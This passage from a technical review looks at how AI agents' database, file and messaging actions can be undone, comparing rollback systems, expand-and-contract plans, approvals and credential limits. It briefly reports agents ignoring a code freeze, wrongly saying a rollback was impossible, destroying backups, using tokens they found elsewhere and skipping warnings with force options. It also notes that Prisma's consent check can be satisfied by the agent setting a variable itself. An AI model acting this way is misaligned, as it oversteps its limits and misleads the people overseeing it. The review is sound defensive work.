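The new ratings matched the registry for 58 of the 68 tools it labels R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 it labels R1, R2 or R3. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that label. Some of the new ratings may be wrong, but mistakes matter most in R1, because the agent may change something without asking first.

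### Undoing a table that somebody has used since

In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table in SQLite and then reversed the change by dropping the table. This returned the database to its earlier state when the table was an ordinary one that nobody else had touched. When they repeated the test and a second user added a row before the undo, dropping the table deleted that row too.

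The database matched its starting state exactly in both versions of the test, so a before-and-after comparison would have passed each time. To catch the loss, a test also has to check that later work has survived. When the researchers added a guard that checked for later changes, it blocked the table drop and the row survived.

They found the same problem in git and with text files. When a contributor committed a change after the agent did, the usual git command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Restoring a saved copy of a text file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials that included them. A tool that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

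A database can make a similar check before it reverses a changed value. Suppose an agent wrongly changed Ada Lovelace's number from 555-0100 to 555-0199:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET phone = '555-0100'
WHERE id = 42 AND phone = '555-0199';
```

This command restores the old number only if the agent's number is still there. If Ada has since entered a third number, the command changes nothing. Commands of this type behaved this way in the SQLite trials, both when the row was unchanged and when someone had edited it since.

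The trials were small, and the second user always finished before the undo began. On a busy database, another user could add a row between the guard's check and the `DROP TABLE`, so the undo would need to lock the table before checking it.

### Who decides, when, and from what evidence

Few agent systems can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability. The systems that offer it differ in how they determine what can be undone.

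#### Labels that people assign in advance

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give each tool one of four fixed labels before the task begins: idempotent (by which they mean read-only), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They want agents to cope when users change their minds partway through a task. If an agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, the agent has to send a correction. If it has made an irreversible payment that conflicts with the new plan, it can't fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues prove this, though it follows directly from their definitions. A more capable model still can't unsend an email, so the remedy is to give agents tools with better ways to undo actions.

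Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for the work from that point on, and plans again. The main experiment, on DeepSeek-V3, had 1,008 runs. The method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as the 3.17 for starting from scratch. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting from scratch.

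That comparison favors the method because the user's change of mind always came immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was usually only one step to discard. In simulated runs where the change came after all such actions, the figures were 2.10 and 7.67. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07 for quality, no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the user's new request.

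The tools were simulated and came with their labels, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could label real tools correctly, which can be difficult. Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data "without backup" as an irreversible action, but a fixed label on a delete command can't show whether a backup exists when the command runs.

#### A search just before each action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses more current evidence. A person first writes rules for which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. Before the agent changes anything, a program searches these rules for a way back and checks their conditions against the current data. Each step of the way back gets a score from 0 to 1, and the lowest score counts for the whole sequence. For example, if the steps score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81, which just passes the threshold of 0.80. If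 the plan also includes an email to a customer, the score falls to 0 and the program blocks the plan.

Kang and colleagues tested this on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the two strongest models did worse. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program had blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to make.

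The airline gains may have come simply from blocking more actions. In one variant, the program had no usable rule for reversing any change, so it blocked almost all of them. The model tested with this variant gained 0.087 in reward, compared with 0.080 when the program had all its rules. The rewards also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

POLAR's program never carries out the reversal it finds, whereas PostgresAI's system rehearses changes on a clone. The difference matters because a correctly labelled action can still be hard to reverse in practice. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate applications through the screen. Before a rollback, the system shows the user which effects it can't compensate for automatically. In tests, it restored an earlier state in four of six trials, while two agents without such a system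 failed all eight of theirs.

#### A model's plan, or a measurement afterwards

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to groups of AI agents. Each operation has its own compensation, and the system records inputs, outputs, reasons and the links between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system can follow those links and cancel the hotel and train that depended on the flight. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensations when the system plans the work.

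This approach can handle tasks that no one has written rules for, but it relies on the model to identify which actions can be undone. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't roll back his database. Chang and Geng also describe compensation as a return to the original state, which isn't true if the hotel charges a cancellation fee.

Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs cloud services and judges each repair after making it. The system keeps a stack of its actions and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the repair. If it rejects the repair, an "undo agent" reverses the actions. Measuring the real result gives better evidence than predicting it, but the measurement comes too late if the action was irreversible. It can also miss lost data. At Linear, caches hid the damage, so a check in the first few minutes might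 have missed it.

| System | Who decides | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility Classes | People, with AI help, write the registry, and operators can override it | In advance, with adjustments for each call | Tool documentation, the details of the call and confirmation of any saved copy |
| Revisable by Design | Whoever labels the tools | Before the task | A fixed label for each tool |
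| POLAR | A person writes the rules and a program applies them | Just before each change | The rules and the current data |
| SagaLLM | A language model | While planning the work | The model's knowledge of the task |
| STRATUS | A program that applies a severity measure | After the action | The measured state of the service |

### The same action in a different situation

A label on a tool can only describe what usually happens. Whether someone can undo a particular action also depends on the circumstances, which can change after the agent has acted.

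| What differs | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed | Adding a column a minute ago | Adding a column that customers have filled in for a month |
| Other users' changes | Creating a table that is still empty | Creating a table that now holds a colleague's rows |
| Permissions | Deleting data that the agent's owner can restore | Deleting data that only the hosting company can restore |
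| Disclosure | Putting a wrong price in a draft | Publishing a wrong price that customers have acted on |

The ability to undo an action can expire, which makes it hard for a system to classify the action as reversible before it happens. PlanetScale allows a schema change to be reverted for 30 minutes, so a change made at 2 p.m. can be undone at 2:20 but not at 2:40. Waghmare and Sufi's registry can record such time limits, but an operator also needs to estimate how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

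An agent needs access to backups to reverse its own mistakes, but if it can alter them, it can also destroy them, as Claude Code did in the incident the OECD recorded. Giving the agent an account that can read backups but not change them would avoid most of this danger.

The record of what to undo also has to survive a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that many undo systems for agents keep this record inside the program that runs the agent. If that program crashes, the record may be lost when someone needs it to undo the agent's actions.

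Undoing actions is even harder when several agents work at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) requires that aborting one agent's task not reverse another agent's work. It proposes giving each task an identifier and using it to label every change the task makes in any system. To abort the task, a program would restore earlier versions where a system keeps them and run compensations elsewhere. This would separate independent changes made at the same time, but it wouldn't settle what to do when one change depends on another. For example, if one agent adds a `status` column and another fills it in, removing the column would delete the second agent's work.

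Disclosure is the exception, because it can never be undone, whatever happens later. A fixed label therefore suits it well, which may be why watching for data leaks gave the clearest benefit in the replayed runs.

For most database changes, a fixed label is safer as a starting point than as a final answer. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, labels one schema migration "compensatable". That may be right for that migration, but a label for all migrations would have to cover both adding an empty column and dropping a full one. It makes sense to start with the worst-case label and relax it only when a program has confirmed that a copy of the data exists, that the account can restore it and that nobody has changed the data since. The program would have to check for changes again just before any undo.

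Even if actions could be reliably sorted by whether they can be undone, the sorting would not show how much harm an action does before someone reverses it. A restart may lose no data, but it still interrupts every customer who is using the database. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as an addition to limits on severity and permissions, not a replacement.

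## Could agents be required to plan in expand-and-contract form?

An operator could require an agent to plan every risky change the way engineers plan a migration, with additions first and removals last. Such a rule would specify the order of the actions and the evidence needed between them, which labels on single actions don't. Products already include parts of this rule, but no published experiment appears to have compared agents with and without it.

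### What the rule would ask for

Before changing anything, the agent would list the steps of the task and state four things about each one:

- its effect, including the data and systems it changes
- its undo procedure, as something a person or program can actually run
- how long that undo will keep working
- the evidence that must exist before the next step starts

A step counts as destructive if it has no undo, or if the undo will probably expire before anyone notices a mistake. If the undo works for a time *u* and a mistake could stay hidden for a time *m*, the step is destructive if *u* < *m*. Suppose a hosting company keeps deleted disks for 48 hours. Deleting the disk behind a busy website is recoverable, because customers would complain within minutes, but deleting a disk used only for month-end accounts is destructive, because *m* can be as long as 31 days.

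Destructive steps come last. Each needs its own approval from a person who has seen the evidence from the earlier steps, so nobody can approve a deletion when the agent writes the plan.

A single step, in a form that a program can read, might look like this:

```yaml
step: 5
effect: staff and programs read files from the new store
undo: set READ_STORE back to "old"
undo_lasts: until step 6 stops saving files to the old store
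evidence: nothing has read the old store for 35 days
```

### A plan for moving a company's files

Suppose a company keeps two million documents, totaling six terabytes, in an old file store and asks an agent to move them to a new store and delete the old copies. Staff use a document program with separate settings for where it reads files and where it saves them. The old store's host can restore a deleted store up to 30 days after deletion.

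| Step | Undo | How long the undo lasts | Evidence needed before the next step | Who lets the step start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new store with the same access rights | Delete the new store | Until step 6 | Test accounts can open the same folders as before, and no others | **A person, who approves the whole plan** |
| 2. Save and delete files in both stores | Go back to the old store alone | Until step 6 | A full day's changes match in both stores | A program that checks the evidence |
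| 3. Copy the existing files | Delete the copies | Until step 6 | The copying job has covered every folder | The same program |
| 4. Compare checksums of all files | Nothing to undo | Not applicable | No file is missing or different | The same program |
| 5. Read from the new store | Switch reads back | Until step 6 | Nothing has read the old store for 35 days | The same program |
| 6. Stop saving to the old store | Copy newer files back and save to both again | Until step 7, with more to copy back each day | Nothing has used the old store for another 30 days | The same program |
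| 7. Delete the old copies | Ask the host to restore the store | 30 days | | **A person, who has seen the evidence** |

Until step 6, the old store stays complete and current, so the company can abandon the move by switching its document program back. After that, it would also have to copy back the files saved since, which would come to 120,000 after 30 days if staff save 4,000 a day.

The second approval should cover a list of files rather than a command. The person approves two million file names with their checksums, and the job may delete only those files from the old store. If a forgotten scanner saves an invoice there the night before the deletion, the job does not delete it.

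Some companies won't have room for two copies of everything, so they can't leave all the deletions until the end. They could move one department at a time, with a separate plan and deletion approval for each.

### Where an operator could enforce the rule

The rule is only useful if it still works when the agent gets a step wrong. Suppose that in step 3 the agent reverses the two locations in its copy command:

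```sh
rsync -a --delete /new/ /old/
```

`rsync` is a common program for copying files. This command deletes everything in the old store that the new one lacks, which at that point is nearly all of the two million documents. The agent's plan still describes the step as a copy that anyone can undo by deleting the new files.

If the rule exists only in the prompt, the agent has to notice its own mistake. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was also only an instruction. Madden argues that agents bypass warnings that block their goal, and that tools make this easy. When a warning stops a command, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, such as `--force`.

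Agents also depart from their plans in small ways. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares agents' plans with the actions that followed. In one household example, the agent plans to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, does so, and then adds a `move` command that wasn't in the plan. The extra command is harmless there, but an unplanned `move` on a file server could make a document unavailable to programs that use it.

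A program that checks the plan can catch the reversed copy if it works out the effect from the command, not the agent's description. It needs a rule for `--delete`, though, and would miss the same command inside a script. Prisma 8 takes this approach to schema changes, which are easier to classify, and marks each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. An update that overwrites every phone number would presumably count as "data", so even these classes don't always show that values will be lost.

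The checker must also make sure the agent runs the same plan that was checked. Prisma stores a fingerprint of each compiled migration and refuses to run the migration if its files have changed since. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a running system that compares the plan with the agent's actual writes. It holds the changes in a separate layer, and its commit step refuses any write the agent didn't declare. This system would stop the reversed copy, because the agent declared changes only to the new store.

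Restricting credentials is the strongest option. If the agent's account can read the old store but not change it, the reversed command fails however it is labeled in the plan. Only a separate program's account can delete from the old store, and the program uses it only after the second approval. PostgresAI's design withholds write access from its AI models in the same way.

However, credentials can't stop the agent from doing something permitted but unwise, such as copying salary records into a folder that all staff can open. Its permissions also have to change as the plan progresses. After step 6, the new store holds the only copy of recent files, so the agent should lose its write access there once the copying is finished.

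| Where the rule is enforced | Reversed copy command | Salary files copied to an open folder | Token the agent finds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Runs unless the agent notices | Happens unless the agent notices | The agent may use it |
| Checker that reads the plan | Stopped if the checker has a rule for it | Stopped only if the plan includes an access test | Not in the plan, so the checker never sees it |
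| Credentials | Fails, because the account can't delete old files | Happens, because the account may write there | Works if the token is powerful enough |

The last column describes what happened at PocketOS. An operator who relies on credentials therefore has to find and remove any other credentials the agent can reach.

### Prisma's checks on agents

Prisma (2025) added a check in August 2025 that detects when a popular coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is running its command-line tool. If the agent tries `prisma migrate reset --force`, which erases the database, the tool blocks the command and returns an error with instructions to stop, explain the danger and ask the user for explicit consent.

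According to Prisma's page on the command, the agent sets a variable called `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` after the user agrees, then runs the command again. Because the agent sets the variable, its presence doesn't show that anybody agreed. The check makes an accidental reset less likely, but it is closer to a rule in the prompt than to a restriction on credentials.

The check also covers only the commands that Prisma anticipated. Prisma (2026) extended it to `db push --accept-data-loss` in July 2026, nearly eleven months after the first release. Later that month, a schema comparison command emptied a live database.

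Prisma 8 has no reset command. Its `db update` command, meant for development databases, stops when a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. An option lets the agent accept the listed operations but no others. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database's password can still connect directly and run any command. As a remedy, Madden described in July a forthcoming service that would run migrations remotely for databases Prisma hosts. It would first try the migration on a copy of the production database. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but not the database's password.

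Prisma's guide to expand and contract includes a prompt for coding agents, which shows how easily an agent could follow the form without its safeguards. The prompt has the agent add a `status` column, fill it, update the program's code and drop the old `published` column, all on a development database. It then gives the command for production, which applies every pending migration, including the one that drops `published`.

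The prompt itself doesn't mention deploying the new program before the drop, or asking a person. It includes an option that confirms the column's deletion in advance. The full guide, which the prompt links to, does say to wait until nothing uses `published`, but an agent that followed only the numbered instructions would add and drop the columns in production with one command.

### Reviewing changes and delaying deletion

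Some services already separate proposing a change from making it, as PlanetScale does with its deploy requests. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, has a similar feature for servers and settings. Abdelwahab describes "staged changes", which take effect only when the user deploys them. Until then, the user can review the differences and discard individual changes. Railway's own agent has to stage all destructive operations.

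Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has been harder to rely on. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the delay now covered volumes deleted through the API, and Abdelwahab had promised it for "all deletes".

On June 18, whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, asked Railway to restore a project deleted by mistake with the command-line tool. An employee replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The May announcement concerned volumes, so the delay may not have covered deleting a whole project this way, or the employee may have been out of date. Either way, an agent relying on Railway's statements could have wrongly declared that the deletion could be undone for 48 hours. The public thread closed without any record of whether Railway recovered the data.

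The length of the delay matters too. Neo4j, a database company, gives customers 30 days to restore a deleted project (*Delete and restore projects*). That is long enough to notice most faults in work done weekly, while 48 hours doesn't cover a long weekend. But keeping deleted data can cause problems. In the forum post *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user couldn't redeploy a service because a deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. Neo4j avoids this by ending charges and resource use as soon as the customer deletes the project.

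### Rehearsing on a database branch

A database branch is a writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. An agent can run its whole plan on a branch, including the final deletion, then discard it. Dascalescu, in *Every AI agent needs a database it can break*, calculates the storage savings for Xata, which sells such branches. Fifty ordinary copies of a one-terabyte database take 50 TB, while fifty branches that each change 0.1% of the data take about 1.05 TB in total.

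Migrations can change far more than 0.1% of the data. If each of fifty branches runs a backfill that rewrites a table holding a fifth of the data, together they need roughly 10 TB on top of the original.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current systems support agents that create many branches. Its five workflows repeatedly create a branch, change it and query the result. In the software development workflow, five workers each take 20 steps, and every step includes a schema change and a data change. Each system had two hours per workflow, and none finished all five. The two that got the furthest were Neon and Dolt, a database that versions its data much as git versions code.

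| Workflow | Steps completed on Neon | Steps completed on Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 25 of 100 | All |
| Reproducing a failure | All | All |
| Cleaning data | 26 of 200 | All |
| Searching a tree of possible actions | 33 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Simulation | 348 of 1,000 | Unknown |

Neon gives each live branch its own computing resources, which makes queries fast, but the hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Creating a branch on Neon took up to 25 times as long as on Dolt, and switching to one took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. The comparison isn't exact, because Ang and colleagues used Neon over a network and ran Dolt on their own server.

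These limits matter less for rehearsing a migration than for the searches the benchmark mostly represents. A seven-step plan needs one branch, or seven if the agent keeps a copy after every step, and either number is within Neon's limit. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that created the benchmark, says today's workloads don't fully stress such databases. The tests date from March 2026, so the systems may have improved since.

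A bigger problem is that customers normally don't use a branch, so tests on it, like tests on PostgresAI's clones, can miss faults that appear only under real traffic. A branch of a live database also contains real customer data, which the agent could disclose.

### Messages and payments have no old version to keep

An expand phase adds a new structure beside the old one, which isn't possible with an action like sending an email. *Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, has this limit too. It saves a snapshot before each destructive action on the operator's own systems, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside parties.

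Operators can still split some of these actions. Suppose the agent has to tell 5,000 customers that links to their shared files have changed. It can draft the message for a person to read, then send it to ten employees, then to 50 customers, and later to everyone else. If one of the first 50 customers reports a broken link, the other 4,950 never receive the faulty message. This limits how many people get a wrong message, but it doesn't undo the ones already sent. A ten-minute delay before sending helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

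For card payments, a shop can often place a hold on the money and collect it later. If the courier booking for Grace Hopper's $50 coat fails, the shop releases the hold and doesn't need to refund her. But she can't spend the $50 in the meantime, and holds expire. A bank transfer may have no equivalent of a hold, so it has to go at the end of the plan with its own approval.

The rule would therefore still be useful despite the objection, but for fewer tasks. For a task that consists mainly of sending messages or money, the plan would be little more than a request for approval.

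### Approving seven steps or two

If a person had to approve every step of the file move, the company would need seven approvals, where a single command needs one at most. An operator whose agents carry out 20 such plans a week would have 140 decisions to make, which would take more than 23 hours at ten minutes each. Approving only the plan and the final deletion would leave 40 decisions, which would take under seven hours. Plans would also finish sooner, because an agent whose copying job ends at 2 a.m. could start the next step without waiting for someone to wake up.

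The reviewer loses little with two approvals when a program can check the evidence between them, as it can with checksums. If step 4 finds a missing file, the plan stops and a person looks into it. Other evidence needs human judgement every time. For example, someone has to check the sample of difficult names before reads move to the new columns.

People may also pay more attention to each request if there are fewer of them. Those who see as many requests as Waghmare and Sufi's rule produced may start to approve them out of habit. An expand-and-contract plan puts the human decision at the point where a mistake would do the most harm.

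Approving a plan in advance means trusting its description of six steps. That is reasonable only if a checker verifies the description or restricted credentials prevent the agent from departing from it.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Each step can pass inspection while the plan as a whole destroys data. Suppose an agent is asked to reduce storage costs as well as move the files. It first shortens the old store's recovery period from 30 days to zero. This deletes nothing, and anyone can change the setting back in a few seconds. Several steps later it deletes the old copies. The plan still lists "restore within 30 days" as the undo for that deletion, but the first step has made that impossible.

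Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that most permission systems judge one request at a time and can't check whether a sequence of allowed actions is itself allowed. Tallam proposes judging the whole plan before it runs and keeping a record of what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has read confidential files might lose permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. Tallam measured parts of a trial implementation but hasn't tested the full design on a benchmark with live agents.

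A checker for expand-and-contract plans could use a simpler rule. Whenever a step changes backups, recovery periods or access rights, the checker would verify every undo that depends on them. It would verify those undos again just before the deletion, since another agent or an employee may have changed the settings in the meantime. This would catch the shortened recovery period, but not an agent that spread a harmful change over several separate plans, which is a reason to keep the record across plans as well.

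### An undo procedure can be empty

If an agent has to fill in an undo for each step, what it writes may be as useless as an empty `down` method. Even a plausible undo may not work. Kang and colleagues say that even the undo sequences their program derives from hand-written rules are hypotheses, not proof that recovery will succeed.

The best reply is to test the undo before relying on it. On a branch, a program can apply the step, add some new rows as a customer would, run the undo and check that the old data and the new rows survive. For the file move, the company could restore 300 randomly chosen files from its backup. If all of them come back intact, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the files would fail. This test shows that the procedure works, but it can't replace the full comparison in step 4, because 1% of two million files is still 20,000.

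A saved copy is also better than an undo that a model writes afterwards. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's own instructions. Putting back the saved instructions restored the agent's earlier behaviour. An undo written by a model that couldn't see the old version didn't fully restore it. The two methods differed by about 0.16 on a scale where 1 presumably means complete restoration. The comparison covered only three very similar model-written undos and used different tasks for the two methods.

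Some undo procedures can't be tested realistically. The company can test the host's recovery service on a small spare store, but it won't delete six terabytes to check that the service can restore them.

### Plans that stop halfway

An agent can crash in the middle of a step and leave its plan unfinished. *UndoBench* measured how well agents recover from such faults, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four multi-part tasks, one of them a schema migration. The figures below count only cases where the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong.

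| When the fault occurred | Recovered by retrying | Recovered by checking the state, then retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

Two other recovery methods also scored zero when the fault came partway through. The method that checked first recovered only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment, where the agent could see which part already existed. In the schema migration, the fault left a partly created table that didn't match the database's own records, and no method repaired it.

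Small steps should help, because a crash is more likely to fall between two steps than inside one. The evidence required for each step also gives the agent something to check before it retries. Prisma 8 works this way, skipping any operation whose result is already in place. In another *UndoBench* test, the servers recognised repeated requests and ignored them, which raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 33% to 97%. But the benchmark didn't compare large steps with small ones, so the advantage of small steps is an inference.

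Plans can also go unfinished because nobody returns for the last step, as Hodgson saw in human teams. Agents could make this worse by starting plans faster than people approve deletions. Prisma had a similar problem with the test environments it creates for proposed code changes. They piled up and used the customer's database allowance until someone removed them. Since July 2026, Prisma has deleted any environment that goes 48 hours without new code, unless the user has marked it to keep.

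Automatic deletion suits disposable copies, but it would defeat the purpose of the final approval in a real plan. An operator could instead give each plan an owner and a review date, and stop an agent from starting new plans while too many deletions are overdue. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the old copies of the company's files cost $120 a month. That is cheap for a few extra weeks of safety, but 30 forgotten plans of that size would cost $3,600 a month.

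### The nearest experiments

In the closest experiment, by Kang and colleagues, a program refused changes it couldn't find a way to reverse, with mixed results. But their agents didn't plan in stages. An expand-and-contract rule might do better on the product returns that the program blocked, because it would send them to a person for approval.

*BRIDGE* (2026) tested the value of rollback more directly, in a system that repairs faulty hand-offs between agents. The full system completed 75.6% of tasks. Without the ability to roll back repairs that failed a check, it completed 56.7%, less than the 63.3% that agents completed with no repairs. This suggests that repairs can do more harm than good when they can't be reversed, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070).

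*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot, kept the model and the prompt fixed and changed only the interface the agent used. Higher-level interfaces, including one that grouped changes into transactions, made the agent more reliable. They didn't reduce how often it damaged something outside its task, and neither did a list of forbidden commands. The pilot had four to 20 runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that an agent that completes more tasks also causes less damage.
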